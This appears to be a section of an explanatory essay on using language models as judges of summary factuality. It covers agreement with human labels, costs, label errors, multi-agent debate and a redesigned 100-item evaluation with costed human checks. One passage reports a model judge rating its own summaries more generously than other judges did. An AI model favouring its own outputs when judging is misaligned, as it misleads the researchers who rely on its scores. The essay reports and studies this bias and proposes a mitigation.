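In some recent tests, AI judges agree with human labels more than human annotators agree with each other. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, GPT-5.5 matched the human labels on 94% of 880 sentences from news summaries, while two annotators agreed on 87% of a smaller sample. In *DocScope* (2026), a test of how well models understand long documents, Qwen3.6-Plus had a kappa of 0.88 with human labels on factual consistency and four other models scored between 0.77 and 0.79, while the human annotators had an alpha of 0.61. Both comparisons slightly favor the AI, because combining people's answers or settling their disagreements removes some individual mistakes from the labels.

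AI judges are also cheap. Nahum and colleagues estimated in 2024 that AI labels cost between 100 and 1,000 times less than human ones. The best judge can still be too expensive for a large study. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 agreed best with human labels on faithfulness, but used Kimi because of the cost. The researchers adjusted the judge's instructions using 540 human-labelled examples, then tested the judges on 108 others to see whether the instructions worked on new examples.

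A judge's measured accuracy depends on whose labels researchers use. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared AI judges with two annotators who labelled mostly different claims. GPT-5.2 agreed with one annotator on 94% of claims and with the other on 82%. In 12 of its 18 disagreements with the second annotator, GPT-5.2 rejected a claim that the annotator accepted. The researchers think GPT-5.2 applied a stricter standard to overstated claims.

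Judges can also miss information that is true but absent from the source. Peisakhovsky and colleagues tested four models from 2024, and the best had an F1 of 0.67 for finding individual errors. The models most often missed true additions, such as naming the asteroid Ryugu when the source mentions only "an asteroid". When the researchers replaced true additions with false ones, GPT-4o detected 88% of the replacements. It had apparently missed the originals because they matched its background knowledge. Newer judges may do better, but a study that checks strictly against the source should test for this weakness.

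A model judge may also favour one of the systems. Min and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its own summaries more generously than other models did, while Llama 3.1 rated its own more harshly. The judge should therefore come from a different model family than the systems it compares.

Koupaee and colleagues found more errors by having several AI agents debate whether a summary was faithful than by using a single model. They had noticed that a model can often explain what is wrong with a summary once it is told that the summary is unfaithful. They therefore told half of the agents to start from the belief that the summary was faithful and the other half to start from the opposite belief. The agents debated until they agreed or reached a limit on rounds, and then other models decided. This method needs many more model calls than using a single model.

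Researchers score AI judges against human labels, which may miss errors. Suppose 20 out of 100 summaries contain an error and annotators found only 10 of those 20. A perfect judge would disagree with the labels on the other 10 and score 90%, while a judge that missed the same 10 as the annotators would score 100%. The judge that agrees most with people could therefore be the less accurate one.

Correcting the labels can change the results considerably. After Nahum and colleagues corrected them, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%, while DeBERTa-v3, a much smaller model trained for the task, fell from second to eighth place out of nine. But they rechecked only labels that conflicted with the AI models' combined answer, so the corrections could only raise that answer's score.

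A fairer test of an AI judge would use planted errors and a blind recheck of a random sample, including cases where people and the AI agreed. An AI judge that passes is a reasonable choice for studies too large for people to check. In a study of 100 items, people can still review the judge's findings.

### A redesigned evaluation of 100 items

Suppose that researchers compare systems A and B on 100 news articles like the Harwick story. They can keep majority votes for grammar, coherence and saliency, and replace the vote on factuality with a check of every claim:

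1. Three annotators read each source and choose the better summary on grammar, coherence and saliency, with ties allowed.
2. A language model splits both summaries into claims. In the study of AI browsers, GPT-5.5 did a similar job well, with 204 of 206 sentences judged accurate.
3. Two other annotators see the summaries side by side and check every claim against the source. If they reject a claim, they copy the faulty words and the relevant source sentence, or write that the source doesn't mention it.
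4. An AI model unrelated to A and B also looks for errors. The annotators don't see its answers.
5. An expert reviews every reported claim and decides whether it is an error, a false alarm or ambiguous. The expert doesn't know which system made the claim, or whether a person or the AI reported it.
6. The expert also checks 50 randomly chosen claims that nobody reported.

Like the Harwick summaries, each pair might contain 11 claims, or 1,100 in total. If annotators and the AI report 150 of them, the human judgements add up as follows:

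| Task | Calculation | Judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on three criteria | 100 items × 3 annotators × 3 questions | 900 |
| Claim checks | 1,100 claims × 2 annotators | 2,200 |
| Expert review of reported claims | | 150 |
| Expert check of unreported claims | | 50 |
| Total | | 3,300 |

The original design, with three annotators answering four questions, needed 1,200 judgements. Most of the extra judgements in the new design are quick checks of single claims, so the total time rises proportionally less than the number of judgements. At eight minutes per annotator and item, the original takes 40 hours. Without the factuality question, each annotator might take seven minutes per item, or 35 hours in total. If reading a source takes five minutes and checking each claim takes 41 seconds, as in Krishna and colleagues' study, the two claim checkers need about 42 hours. The expert needs another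 seven hours at two minutes per claim. The total is about 84 hours, roughly twice the original. Using one claim checker instead of two would save 21 hours but find fewer errors.

For the Harwick story, the expert might receive two reports, both about summary A:

| Reported problem | Reported by | Expert's decision |
|---|---|---|
| The repairs cost £4.2 million, but the source says £2.4 million | One of the two annotators | Error |
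| "After" suggests that the cracks caused the closure, which the source doesn't state | AI model | Ambiguous |

Summary A has one confirmed error and summary B has none, so B wins on factuality, where the original majority vote was a tie. A still wins on grammar and coherence.

When both summaries have the same number of confirmed errors, the researchers record a tie and note whether both are accurate or both contain errors. They also report how many of each system's 100 summaries contain an error and whether counting the ambiguous claims would change the winner.

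The expert's random check gives a rough estimate of how many errors everyone missed. If 2 of the 50 unreported claims the expert checks are wrong, about 38 of all 950 are probably wrong. With such a small sample, the true number could be from about 5 to 130.
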